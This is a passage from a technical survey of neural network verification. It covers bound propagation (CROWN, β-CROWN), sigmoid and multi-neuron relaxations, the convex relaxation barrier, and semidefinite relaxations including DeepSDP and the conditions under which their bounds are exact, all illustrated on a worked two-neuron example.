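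Backward substitution consists mostly of matrix products, which graphics processors handle well. In branch-and-bound, Xu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 30 times over a basic verifier that solves an LP for each subproblem, and of up to 3 times over the best complete verifiers of the time. They still had to call an LP solver occasionally, because splitting neurons can produce a combination of signs that no input allows. Plain bound propagation may fail to detect this, so the search could end without an answer. The successor method, β-CROWN, adds a multiplier β for each split, which brings the condition z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 into the backward pass. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), this removes the need for an LP at each subproblem and lets the verifier bound thousands of them in parallel. On three CIFAR-10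 networks, *Beta-CROWN* (2021) found that tuning β helped more than tuning α, and that tuning both worked best.

In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) extend the method beyond image classifiers to any function built from operations that have linear bounds, such as a neural controller combined with the equations of the machine it controls. They bound the whole expression to prove properties such as the stability of the controlled system.

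### Slopes and offsets for sigmoids

The same approach works for the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), although it has no straight pieces. Its graph curves upward for negative z and downward for positive z. If l ≥ 0, any tangent is a valid upper line, and the chord between the two end points is a valid lower line. If u ≤ 0, the chord is a valid upper line, and any tangent is a valid lower line. If l < 0 < u, CROWN uses an upper line that passes through the left end point and touches the curve at some positive z, which it finds by binary search. The lower line passes through the right end point and touches the curve at a negative z.

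To tune the slope by gradient ascent, a verifier needs the offset as a function of the slope. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derive one. The sigmoid's derivative is 1/(2 + 2·cosh z), so its slope equals α at the two points z = t and z = −t, where

t = arccosh(1/(2α) − 1).

The upper line is the tangent at t, with offset σ(t) − αt, and the lower line is the tangent at −t, with offset σ(−t) + αt. For α = 0.1, t is about 2.06, so the upper line is 0.1z + 0.681 and the lower line is 0.1z + 0.319. Both are valid on intervals such as [−6, 6].

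A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, and l and u further narrow the range of permitted slopes. The flattest upper tangent touches the curve at u, and the steepest passes through the left end point. Tuning the slopes can change the sign of the weight on a neuron, so the neuron may need an upper line at one step and a lower line at the next. Chevalier and colleagues therefore recompute the signs at every step.

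### Where interval limits still enter

The ReLU's upper line depends on l and u, so looser limits give looser linear bounds. If an earlier step had returned [−4, 4] instead of [−2, 2] for both neurons in the example, the slope would still be 1/2, but each offset would be 2, and the bound on y would be 5 instead of 3.

Verifiers therefore devote much of their computation to these limits. In the 2021 contest, α,β-CROWN used mixed-integer programming to compute the tightest possible limits for as many hidden neurons as time allowed, and used α-CROWN for the rest.

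Even exact limits leave some error. In the example, the limits −2 and 2 are exact, but each upper line meets its ReLU only at those two values. At (1, 0), where y reaches its maximum, both pre-activations are 1, so each line gives 1.5 while the ReLU gives 1. The error is larger for a ball of inputs, because the verifier must first enclose the ball in a box to obtain these lines.

### The convex relaxation barrier

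Better slopes can't reduce the bound of 3 in the example. The values x = (1, 0) and a₁ = a₂ = 1.5 satisfy every constraint of the triangle LP, so its maximum is 3 as well. Salman and colleagues proved that this is a general limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier. Their theorem has these premises:

- The input set is convex.
- The relaxation handles each layer's activation functions separately, enclosing them between a convex function and a concave one.
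- It does so over a box, given by one interval [l, u] for each pre-activation.
- No two outputs of an activation layer depend on the same pre-activation. This holds for ReLUs, sigmoids and max-pooling with windows that don't overlap.

Under these premises, the tightest possible bound comes from the relaxation that uses the smallest convex enclosure of each layer. For ReLU networks, this relaxation is the triangle LP, so Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly cannot give tighter bounds than it does.

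Salman and colleagues also showed that the theorem's limit applies when one takes the dual of the original, non-convex problem instead of relaxing the network first. The best bound from this dual equals the optimum of the same relaxation. Once multipliers replace the equations that link the layers, the problem separates into one minimisation per layer, each of a linear function over the graph of the activation function. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it, so replacing the ReLU with its triangle doesn't change the dual bound.

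Salman and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by solving the triangle LP to bound every hidden neuron and then the output, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. On an MNIST network trained against attacks, at radius 0.1, a fast method with fixed slopes failed to certify 71% of test images and the full LP failed on 62%. A mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit showed that at most 34% were actually vulnerable or misclassified. For a network of the same shape trained with a relaxation in its loss, the figures were 18%, 17% and 14%. The barrier therefore weakens certification most on networks that weren't trained for verification.

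α-CROWN does not break the barrier, although it can beat an LP with fixed limits. Its own limits on hidden neurons come from the same kind of relaxation, so they can't be tighter than those in Salman and colleagues' full computation, and neither can its final bound.

### Treating a neuron's inputs jointly

A method that violates one of the premises might do better. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) still relax one neuron at a time, but they relax the weighted sum and the ReLU together. The triangle encloses the pairs (z, a), whereas they find the smallest convex set that contains all points (x, a) with x in a box and a = ReLU(w·x + b).

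This helps because many inputs share the same weighted sum. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) on the box [−1, 1]², the input (1, −1) gives z = 0, and there the triangle allows any activation from 0 to 1. But (1, −1) is a corner of the box, so it is not an average of other inputs, and the joint relaxation allows only the true value, 0. The theorem of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues gives two upper bounds for this neuron:

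a₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 and a₁ ≤ x₂ + 1.

For the first neuron, the bounds are a₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 and a₁ ≤ x₂ + 1. Their average is the triangle's upper line, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, so the two together are tighter. For the second neuron, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the bounds are a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding a₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives y ≤ 2, which is exact. On this network, the joint relaxation is therefore tighter than the semidefinite relaxation, which gives a bound of 2.414.

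The joint relaxation of a neuron with 20 inputs may require up to 1,847,560 inequalities, but a verifier doesn't have to list them all. Given a candidate point, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues can find the inequality it violates most, or establish that it violates none, in time proportional to the number of inputs. The joint relaxation's upper limit on an activation can be lower than the triangle's by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

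They built two verifiers on this result. OptC2V solves a linear program and adds violated inequalities as needed. FastC2V propagates bounds and uses the inequalities to adapt its upper lines as it runs. In their experiments, FastC2V certified more images than solving the full triangle LP, so a fast method can pass the barrier in practice.

The joint relaxation still assumes that a neuron's inputs fill a box. That is true for the first layer when the input set is a box, as in the example, but in later layers the box again discards correlations between the inputs.

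### Bounds on several neurons at once

A multi-neuron relaxation uses inequalities that contain the activations of several neurons together with their pre-activations. Over the two-neuron example's diamond of possible pairs, |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2,

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

The two sides are equal at all four corners, and the left side is convex in z₁ and z₂, so it can't exceed the right side anywhere inside. Adding the two single-neuron lines gave the same slopes with an offset of 2. With the smaller offset, the bound on y is x₁ + 1, which is at most 2 and again exact.

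Finding such inequalities for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only a few neurons and use ordinary lines with tunable slopes for the rest. To pick the neurons, they borrow branch-and-bound verifiers' rules for choosing which neuron to split next. Those rules favor neurons whose single-neuron bounds are too loose, which are also good candidates for a joint bound. The method first computes single-neuron bounds, then selects neurons, derives joint inequalities for them, tightens all the limits and repeats. The result is sound and never looser than the initial single-neuron bounds.

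Shmuel and Katz added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on robustness questions about fully connected MNIST networks. It solved 49% more of them than Marabou alone and reduced the running time by 17%. They compared it with other bound-tightening methods inside Marabou, so the gain over a verifier such as α,β-CROWN could be quite different.

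## The semidefinite relaxation of a ReLU network

The semidefinite relaxation adds a variable for the product of every pair of values in the network, whereas the relaxations in the previous section place linear inequalities around one neuron or a chosen group of neurons. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced this relaxation for ReLU networks with any number of layers. The relaxation lowers the bound on y in the two-neuron network from 3 to 1 + √2, about 2.414. The convex relaxation barrier does not apply to it, because it does not enclose each layer's activations separately over a box.

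### ReLU as a quadratic constraint

An activation a equals ReLU(z) exactly when

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0.

The equation allows a to be only 0 or z, and the inequalities require a to be the larger of the two. For z = −3, a ≥ 0 rules out −3. For z = 2, a ≥ z rules out 0. This description needs no case distinction and no limits on z. Only the equation makes the problem non-convex.

The input set can take the same form. The limits l ≤ x ≤ u hold exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which multiplies out to

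x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

For x in [−1, 1] this is x² ≤ 1. The quadratic form has an advantage over the two linear inequalities −1 ≤ x and x ≤ 1, because it limits x² as well as x, and the relaxation will treat x² as a separate variable. A ball of radius ρ around x̂ needs only one quadratic inequality, which limits the sum of the squares (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² to ρ².

For the two-neuron network, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, the whole problem becomes: maximise a₁ + a₂ subject to

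- a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ and a₁² = x₁a₁ + x₂a₁
- a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂ and a₂² = x₁a₂ − x₂a₂
- x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1.

So far nothing has been relaxed, and the maximum is still 2.

### One matrix for all the products

Let v be the vector (1, x₁, x₂, a₁, a₂), and let M = vvᵀ be the 5×5 matrix that contains the product of every pair of entries of v. Write M[x₁a₂] for the entry in the row of x₁ and the column of a₂, which is x₁a₂. The first row of M is v, so its entry in the column of x₁, written M[x₁], is x₁.

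Every constraint above is linear in the entries of M. The equation for the first neuron, for example, becomes

M[a₁a₁] = M[x₁a₁] + M[x₂a₁],

and x₁² ≤ 1 becomes M[x₁x₁] ≤ 1. The objective is M[a₁] + M[a₂]. What remains is the requirement that M has the form vvᵀ for some v with first entry 1. A symmetric matrix has this form exactly when

- its top-left entry is 1
- it is positive semidefinite
- it has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

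The first two conditions are convex, but the rank condition is not, since the average of two different matrices of this form has rank two. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang therefore drop the rank condition, which leaves a semidefinite program whose maximum is a sound upper bound on y.

An average of the matrices that several inputs produce satisfies all the linear constraints. Its objective is the average of y over those inputs, which cannot exceed the true maximum, so the relaxation would be exact if it admitted only such averages. It is loose because some positive semidefinite matrices satisfy all the constraints without being an average of matrices from actual inputs.

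*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) gives an exact convex formulation that requires the matrix to be completely positive, a stricter condition than positive semidefiniteness. A completely positive matrix is a sum of matrices wwᵀ in which no entry of w is negative. The paper also proves that the formulation would misrepresent the network if any constraint were removed. Optimising over completely positive matrices is NP-hard in general, so the formulation is useful mainly for explaining why semidefinite relaxations can have large gaps.

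### Each scalar becomes a vector

Every matrix M in the relaxation is positive semidefinite, so its entries are the dot products of some vectors **e**, **x₁**, **x₂**, **a₁** and **a₂**, one for each row. The top-left entry is 1, so **e** is a unit vector. The entry M[x₁] is **x₁**·**e**, so the component of **x₁** along **e** represents the number x₁. The entry M[x₁x₁] is the squared length of **x₁**.

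*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) uses this picture to interpret the rank condition. M has rank one exactly when every vector is a multiple of **e**. The relaxation also allows the vectors to point in other directions.

For a single neuron, the equation a(a − z) = 0 becomes **a**·(**a** − **z**) = 0, so **a** is perpendicular to **a** − **z**. By Thales' theorem, the points that satisfy this form a sphere that has the segment from 0 to **z** as a diameter. Its centre is **z**/2 and its radius is half the length of **z**. The two inequalities keep only the part of the sphere where the component along **e** is at least 0 and at least **z**·**e**. The point of the sphere that lies furthest in the direction of **e** gives the upper limit on the activation:

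**a**·**e** ≤ (**z**·**e** + ‖**z**‖)/2.

This closely resembles the formula ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, but the relaxation replaces |z| with the length of the vector **z**. If **z** is parallel to **e**, that length equals |z| and the limit is exact. As **z** tilts away from **e** with **z**·**e** fixed, its length grows and the limit becomes looser.

The quadratic constraints on the inputs limit this tilt. For x between l and u, the inequality x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu confines **x** to a ball with centre (l + u)/2·**e** and radius (u − l)/2. The ball's surface meets the line through **e** at l·**e** and u·**e**, so **x** cannot tilt at either end and has the most room to tilt near the middle.

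If z itself lies in [l, u], the same inequality limits its squared length, and the upper limit for a single neuron becomes

a ≤ (z + √((l + u)z − lu))/2.

This curve meets the triangle relaxation's upper line at z = l and z = u and never falls below it in between. For the interval [−1, 3], the curve's height at z = 0 is 0.87 and the line's is 0.75. When l = −u, as in the two-neuron network, the curve and the line coincide. Raghunathan and colleagues note that the linear relaxation is tighter for a single ReLU, so any gain from the semidefinite program must come from treating several neurons together.

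Zhang's version of the relaxation replaces the equation with the inequality a(a − z) ≤ 0. For real numbers the two are equivalent, because a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z already prevent the product from being negative. For vectors, the inequality also allows points inside the sphere, and the linear constraints cut this ball down to a spherical cap. With one hidden layer, both versions give the same bound, because if **a** lies inside the sphere, we can lengthen it in a new direction, perpendicular to all the other vectors, until it reaches the surface. This changes only the squared length of **a**, which appears in no other constraint.

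### The two-neuron example

Adding the upper limits for the two neurons, and using **z₁** + **z₂** = 2**x₁**, gives

y ≤ **x₁**·**e** + (‖**z₁**‖ + ‖**z₂**‖)/2.

The first term is at most 1. For the second, the parallelogram law relates the lengths of **z₁** = **x₁** + **x₂** and **z₂** = **x₁** − **x₂**:

‖**z₁**‖² + ‖**z₂**‖² = 2‖**x₁**‖² + 2‖**x₂**‖² ≤ 4.

Two lengths whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2. The second term is therefore at most √2, and y is at most 1 + √2.

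This bound is reached when **x₁** = **e** and **x₂** is a unit vector perpendicular to **e**. Then **z₁** and **z₂** both have length √2 and component 1 along **e**. Each activation can reach (1 + √2)/2, about 1.207, so the semidefinite program's maximum for their sum is exactly 1 + √2, about 2.414.

The linear relaxation omits the correlation expressed by the parallelogram law. For real inputs in the box, this law gives z₁² + z₂² ≤ 4. The law also tightens the earlier bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 to y ≤ x₁ + √2.

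Fixing the input shows how the relaxation links the two activations. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 the true activations are a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0. The triangle relaxation allows a₁ to be anything from 1 to 1.5 and a₂ anything from 0 to 1, in any combination, so their sum can be 2.5. Raghunathan and colleagues plotted the pairs that the semidefinite relaxation allows at this input. They satisfy a₁ ≥ 1, a₂ ≥ 0 and

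(a₁ − 0.5)² + a₂² ≤ 1,

which is part of a disc. If a₁ takes its largest value, 1.5, then a₂ must be 0, and the sum never exceeds 1.914.

### The false solution that remains

At the optimum we can use plane coordinates, with **e** = **x₁** = (1, 0) and **x₂** = (0, 1). The activation vectors are then **a₁** = (1.207, 0.5) and **a₂** = (1.207, −0.5), and their dot products give the matrix:

| M | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | a₁ | a₂ |
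|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| **x₁** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **a₁** | 1.207 | 1.207 | 0.5 | 1.707 | 1.207 |
| **a₂** | 1.207 | 1.207 | −0.5 | 1.207 | 1.707 |

If the matrix came from a single real computation, every entry would be the product of two values in the first row. Here x₂ is 0, but the entry for its square is 1.

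The matrix entries can be read as averages over several inputs. Under this reading, x₁ is always 1, x₂ averages 0, and the square of x₂ averages 1. The real inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), taken equally often, give exactly these averages. But a₁ is 2 for one input and 0 for the other, so it averages 1, whereas the matrix has 1.207.

For a₁ to average 1.207, x₂ would have to be 0.414 about 85% of the time and −2.414 the rest of the time. These values average 0 and their squares average 1, so they satisfy x₂² ≤ 1 on average, even though −2.414 is far outside the box. The second neuron would need the same values with opposite signs, so no single collection of inputs, inside or outside the box, can account for both neurons.

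The matrix also violates an inequality that holds for every real computation. Both a₁ − z₁ and 1 + x₂ are non-negative on the box, so their product can't have a negative average. Expanding the product and inserting the entries of M gives

1.207 − 1 − 0 + 0.5 − 0 − 1 = −0.293.

The relaxation allows this because it has no constraints formed by multiplying inequalities on different variables. Adding such constraints is one of the main ways to tighten it.

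### Many neurons and several layers

With many neurons, the advantage over linear bounds can grow without limit. Raghunathan and colleagues consider one hidden layer with d inputs in [−1, 1] and m neurons, where every weight is +1 or −1 at random and the output is the sum of all the activations. Interval arithmetic bounds the output by md. The triangle LP can do no better than half of that, because at the input 0 each neuron's upper line has height d/2. The semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times

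m√d + d√m.

The proof again uses the lengths of the vectors. No activation vector is longer than its pre-activation vector. The squared lengths of the m pre-activation vectors add up to at most d times the square of the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches any vector. When the weights are random signs, this factor is about √m + √d. With as many neurons as inputs, the linear bound grows like d² and the semidefinite bound like d√d, so their ratio grows at least in proportion to √d. The constant in the theorem is unspecified, so we can't tell from the theorem how large the network must be before the difference matters.

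For a deeper network, v contains the inputs and the activations of every hidden layer. Each activation has the same three constraints as before, with the previous layer's activations in place of the inputs. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, whose own verifier still builds on this relaxation, write out the version with biases. For a neuron with weights w and bias b, the equation a² = a(w·x + b) becomes

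M[aa] = w·M[xa] + b·M[a],

where x now stands for the activations of the layer below.

Long vectors do more harm in deeper networks, because one layer's activation vectors are the next layer's inputs. The input constraints limit the lengths of these vectors only indirectly and loosely. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore also add the inequality a² ≤ (l + u)a − lu for every hidden activation. Interval arithmetic supplies l and u, which must bound the activation itself, so l is 0 for an unstable neuron. Without these extra constraints, the program left more than 90% of test images uncertified. Loose intervals can thus weaken a semidefinite bound too, although the bound doesn't depend on them alone.

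The matrix M grows quickly with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues tested one network that takes MNIST images and has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. M has a row for each of the 784 pixels and 350 hidden neurons and one for the constant 1, which makes 1,135 rows and almost 645,000 distinct entries. The size of M is the main obstacle to using the relaxation on large networks.

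### DeepSDP and quadratic constraints on activations

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) used control theory to derive a closely related semidefinite program, DeepSDP, in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. Control engineers often analyse a system with a complicated component by replacing the component with inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. Anything they can prove from the inequalities alone also holds for the real system. DeepSDP replaces the activation functions with quadratic inequalities in the pre-activation z and the activation a.

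Some of these quadratic constraints concern one neuron at a time. If the output a always lies between p and q, then (a − p)(q − a) ≥ 0. If the graph of the activation function lies between the lines αz and βz, then (a − αz)(a − βz) ≤ 0. The graph of the ReLU always lies on one of the lines 0 and z, so this inequality becomes the equation a(a − z) = 0 of the 2018 relaxation. The method also works for functions that are not piecewise linear, such as tanh, a smooth S-shaped function for which Fazlyab and colleagues intersect several such regions to get a closer fit.

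A bounded slope gives a constraint on two points of the graph. Suppose that the straight line between any two points of the graph has a slope between α and β. Then any two pairs (z, a) and (z′, a′) on the graph satisfy

(a − a′ − α(z − z′))(a − a′ − β(z − z′)) ≤ 0.

For the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh, α = 0 and β = 1 are valid choices. (The sigmoid also allows β = 1/4.)

Because all neurons in a typical network use the same activation function, the two points can belong to two different neurons. For neurons i and j with α = 0 and β = 1, the constraint becomes

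(aᵢ − aⱼ)(aᵢ − aⱼ − zᵢ + zⱼ) ≤ 0.

The difference between two neurons' activations never has the opposite sign to the difference between their pre-activations, and is never larger in magnitude. These constraints, which Fazlyab and colleagues call repeated nonlinearities, can link any two neurons, even in different layers.

Bounds on the pre-activations, which Fazlyab and colleagues compute by interval arithmetic, can tighten the description further. If the bounds imply that a neuron is always active, a ≥ z becomes a = z, and if they imply that it is always inactive, a ≥ 0 becomes a = 0. For two neurons that are both always active, or both always inactive, the inequality between them also becomes an equation.

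### One matrix inequality from the S-procedure

The S-procedure is a method for deriving one quadratic inequality from several others. It multiplies each known inequality by a non-negative number and looks for multipliers that leave a sum of squares. (A known equation can have a multiplier of either sign.) The two-neuron network shows how this certifies a bound. For all real values of x₁, x₂, a₁ and a₂, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

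2.5 − a₁ − a₂ =
(1 − x₁²) + ½(1 − x₂²)
\+ a₁(z₁ − a₁) + a₂(z₂ − a₂)
\+ (a₁ − z₁/2 − ½)² + (a₂ − z₂/2 − ½)² + ½(x₁ − 1)².

Expanding the right-hand side confirms this. When the variables take values that the network actually computes, the terms in the first line on the right are non-negative because the inputs lie in the box, those in the second are 0 because a₁ and a₂ are ReLU outputs, and those in the third are non-negative because they are squares. The right-hand side is therefore never negative, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2.5 on the whole box.

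The multipliers in this proof are 1 and ½ for the two box constraints and 1 for each ReLU equation. A solver searches for the multipliers that give the smallest bound, which are about 0.854 and 0.354 for the box constraints and 1/√2 for the ReLU equations. With these multipliers, the same argument proves y ≤ 1 + √2.

DeepSDP applies this method to a whole network. Testing whether a quadratic expression is a sum of squares amounts to testing whether its matrix is positive semidefinite, so the search for multipliers is itself a semidefinite program. Fazlyab and colleagues write its main constraint as

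M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. P contains the multipliers for the input set, Q those for the activation functions, and S the property to prove. The maps M_in, M_mid and M_out insert the network's weights and biases, so that all three matrices refer to the same vector v of inputs, activations and the constant 1.

The proof that this inequality certifies a bound takes three steps:

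1. Take any input in the set, compute the network's activations, and form v. Multiplying the matrix inequality by v on both sides gives three numbers whose sum is at most 0.
2. The first number is non-negative because the input lies in the set, and the second is non-negative because the activations satisfy their quadratic constraints.
3. The third number is therefore at most 0. To bound an output c·f(x) by d, Fazlyab and colleagues choose S so that this number is 2(c·f(x) − d). Hence c·f(x) ≤ d.

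The matrix inequality is linear in d, so d can be a variable that the program minimises while solving for the multipliers. The property S can also be quadratic, so the program can enclose several outputs at once in an ellipsoid.

In one example, Fazlyab and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons to control a simulated system with two state variables. They used DeepSDP to bound the states the system could reach in one time step from anywhere in a given box. If the bound lies inside the box, a system that starts in the box can never leave it. The largest box for which they could prove this ran from −0.65 to 0.65 in each variable.

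### How the two formulations are related

The 2018 relaxation maximizes the output over the matrix M, while DeepSDP finds the multipliers that give the smallest upper bound on it. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, show that DeepSDP is the dual of a relaxation in M. Each linear constraint on M has one multiplier in DeepSDP, and the condition that M be positive semidefinite corresponds to DeepSDP's matrix inequality. With the same constraints, any bound from DeepSDP is at least as large as the maximum over M. The smallest such bound equals that maximum if both problems have optimal solutions and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded.

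The difference matters for verification when a solver stops early. By weak duality, DeepSDP's multipliers still prove a bound if they satisfy the matrix inequality. A matrix M that satisfies its constraints but is not optimal does not prove an upper bound, because another feasible matrix may give a larger output. A verifier that starts from the formulation in M therefore still needs multipliers to certify a bound.

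The two programs can give different bounds because they contain different constraints. The 2018 relaxation uses intervals to bound the square of each hidden activation, while DeepSDP adds the slope constraints on pairs of neurons. In the two-neuron network, the pair constraint leaves the bound at 1 + √2 because the false solution above satisfies it. In that solution, **a₁** − **a₂** is the unit vector **x₂** and **z₁** − **z₂** is 2**x₂**, so the product in the constraint is −1.

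Fazlyab and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Constraints on pairs of neurons in the same layer made no visible difference, but constraints on pairs in different layers tightened the bounds considerably in deep networks. They also compared DeepSDP with the 2018 relaxation and a linear-programming relaxation on 100 random networks of each depth, all with 10 inputs and an input box of half-width 0.2. For the two shallowest sizes, they used a mixed-integer solver to find the true maximum. The average upper bounds on the output were as follows.

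| Hidden layers | True maximum | DeepSDP | 2018 relaxation | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 |

With one hidden layer, both semidefinite bounds are within about 6% of the true maximum. With two, DeepSDP's bound is on average 24% above the true maximum, and the 2018 relaxation's is 34% above. DeepSDP's advantage over the 2018 relaxation grows from 1% to 18% as layers are added, but the two bounds are still far closer to each other than to the linear program's. These networks have random weights, so the figures may not hold for trained classifiers.

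The pair constraints also add computation. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 499,500 pairs, and Fazlyab and colleagues consider it infeasible to include all of them even for medium-sized networks. Most of the pairs were redundant in their experiments, but they could not tell in advance which ones would tighten the bound.

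## When the semidefinite bound is exact

The semidefinite relaxation drops one condition from the original problem, that the matrix M has rank one. Its bound is exact if and only if some optimal matrix has rank one. Such a matrix equals vvᵀ for a vector v of values that the network computes on some input, so the network reaches the bound. Conversely, a worst-case input gives a feasible matrix of this form, which is optimal if the bound is exact.

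### Collinear vectors

In the vector picture, rank one means that all vectors are collinear with **e**, and it is enough to check the input vectors. If they are multiples of **e**, so is each pre-activation vector **z** = z**e** in the first layer, and the ReLU constraints force the activation vector to be ReLU(z)**e**. The same argument applies to each later layer. In the two-neuron network, the optimal **x₂** is perpendicular to **e**, so the bound of 2.414 is not exact.

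Zhang uses a stricter definition, which also requires the rank-one matrix to be the only optimal one. If two different inputs are both worst cases, the average of their matrices is also optimal but has rank two. Interior-point methods, the standard algorithms for semidefinite programs, converge to an optimal matrix of the highest possible rank, so they return this kind of average, and the user can't read a worst-case input from it. The bound is still exact, which is enough to certify a network.

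### One hidden layer

Zhang's theorems do not concern the usual verification problem. They concern the smallest input change that brings the activations f(x) of the last hidden layer close to a chosen target t:

minimise ‖x − x̂‖ subject to ‖f(x) − t‖ ≤ r.

The usual search for the nearest misclassified input is a limiting case. It requires the output to lie in a half-space, which is the limit of a ball as the target and the radius r both tend to infinity.

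With a single neuron, f(x) = ReLU(x), and a positive target t > r, the nearest solution for x̂ < t − r is x = t − r. The relaxation replaces x with a vector **x**. An activation vector within distance r of t**e** exists only if

‖2t**e** − **x**‖ − ‖**x**‖ ≤ 2r.

The boundary of this region is one branch of a hyperbola (in higher dimensions, a hyperboloid). The branch curves around the origin, opens away from the target and has its tip at (t − r)**e**, the true solution. The relaxation finds the allowed point nearest to x̂**e**. If x̂ is a little below t − r, that point is the tip and the bound is exact. If x̂ is far below t − r, the sides of the hyperbola are nearer than the tip and the bound is not exact. The threshold between these cases is t − x̂ = t²/r.

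For t = 1 and x̂ = −1, the relaxation is loose when r is between 0.5 and 1. At r = 0.8, the true distance is 1.2, but the relaxation gives 1.04.

For a whole layer ReLU(Wx), Zhang proves exactness under two conditions on the weights, the target and r. Let t_min be the smallest entry of the target and let

κ = ‖W‖²·‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector and ‖ ‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in a row. The relaxation is exact if

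- r < t_min/(2(1 + κ)), and
- every entry of Wx̂ − t is smaller in absolute value than t_min²/(2rκ).

The first condition requires a positive target for every neuron and a small tolerance around it. The second requires the starting input not to be too far from the target. Because WWᵀ must be invertible, the layer can't have more neurons than inputs. κ is at least 1 and grows when neurons have nearly parallel weights, which makes both conditions stricter. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For a single neuron with t = 1 and r = 0.2, the second condition allows a gap of 2.5 between x̂ and the target, while the exact limit is 5. The relaxation is also exact when f(x̂) already lies within r of the target, but then the answer is simply 0.

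### Why a second layer breaks exactness

Zhang uses the two-layer network ReLU(ReLU(x)), which computes the same function as ReLU(x), to show that depth alone can make the relaxation loose.

Let **a** be the first activation vector and θ its angle to **e**. For a negative x̂, the distance to minimise is

‖**a**‖ + |x̂|·cos θ.

Tilting **a** away from **e** reduces the second term. In the one-layer network, **a** must lie in a ball around t**e**, so tilting makes **a** longer, and for small r the added length outweighs the reduction. In the two-layer network, the ball constraint applies to the second activation vector, and **a** only has to satisfy the hyperbola condition. An off-axis point on the hyperbola can be almost as close to the origin as the tip, so tilting lengthens **a** less.

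With t = 1, x̂ = −1 and r = 0.4, the true distance is 1.6. The one-layer relaxation gives exactly 1.6, but the two-layer relaxation gives 1.43 because the second ReLU loosens the bound, even though it doesn't change the function.

### DeepSDP with one layer

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) study DeepSDP, which bounds the output over a given input set, so their results concern the verification problem itself. They consider three cases, all with one layer of ReLUs.

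The first case is a single neuron ReLU(x + b) with x in an interval centred on x̂. The exactness result assumes x̂ ≥ −b, so that the pre-activation is not negative at the centre. This means l ≥ −u, which is stricter than necessary. The bound is exact if and only if l ≥ −3u, because that is when the relaxation's upper limit on a single activation, the curve (z + √((l + u)z − lu))/2 from the previous section, is highest at z = u. On the interval [−5, 1], which violates both conditions, the relaxation gives 1.125 at z = 0.25, although the true maximum is 1.

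In the second case, the inputs lie in a box and the weight matrix is diagonal. Each neuron then depends on a different input, so the problem separates into single-neuron problems. The proof sets the weight matrix to the identity and requires each neuron to satisfy the first case's assumption.

The third case is a layer whose inputs fill an ellipsoid, for which Azuma, Kim and Yamashita state that DeepSDP is always exact. In the two-neuron network, replacing the box with the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 makes the semidefinite bound exact, with both the bound and the true maximum of y equal to 2. The disc limits the sum of the squared lengths of **x₁** and **x₂** to 1, so **x₂** must be zero when **x₁** = **e**, whereas the box limits each vector separately and lets **x₂** have length 1.

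But the claim seems too general. A possible counterexample is the sum of the activations of three neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart. Over the same disc, the true maximum is 1. The relaxation allows **x₁** and **x₂** to be perpendicular to each other and to **e**, each with length 1/√2. Every pre-activation vector then has length 1/√2 and component 0 along **e**, so each activation can reach 1/(2√2), and the sum can reach about 1.06. These vectors also satisfy DeepSDP's constraints on pairs of neurons. The theorem must therefore need a further condition for linear objectives over several neurons.

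### Raising the relaxation order

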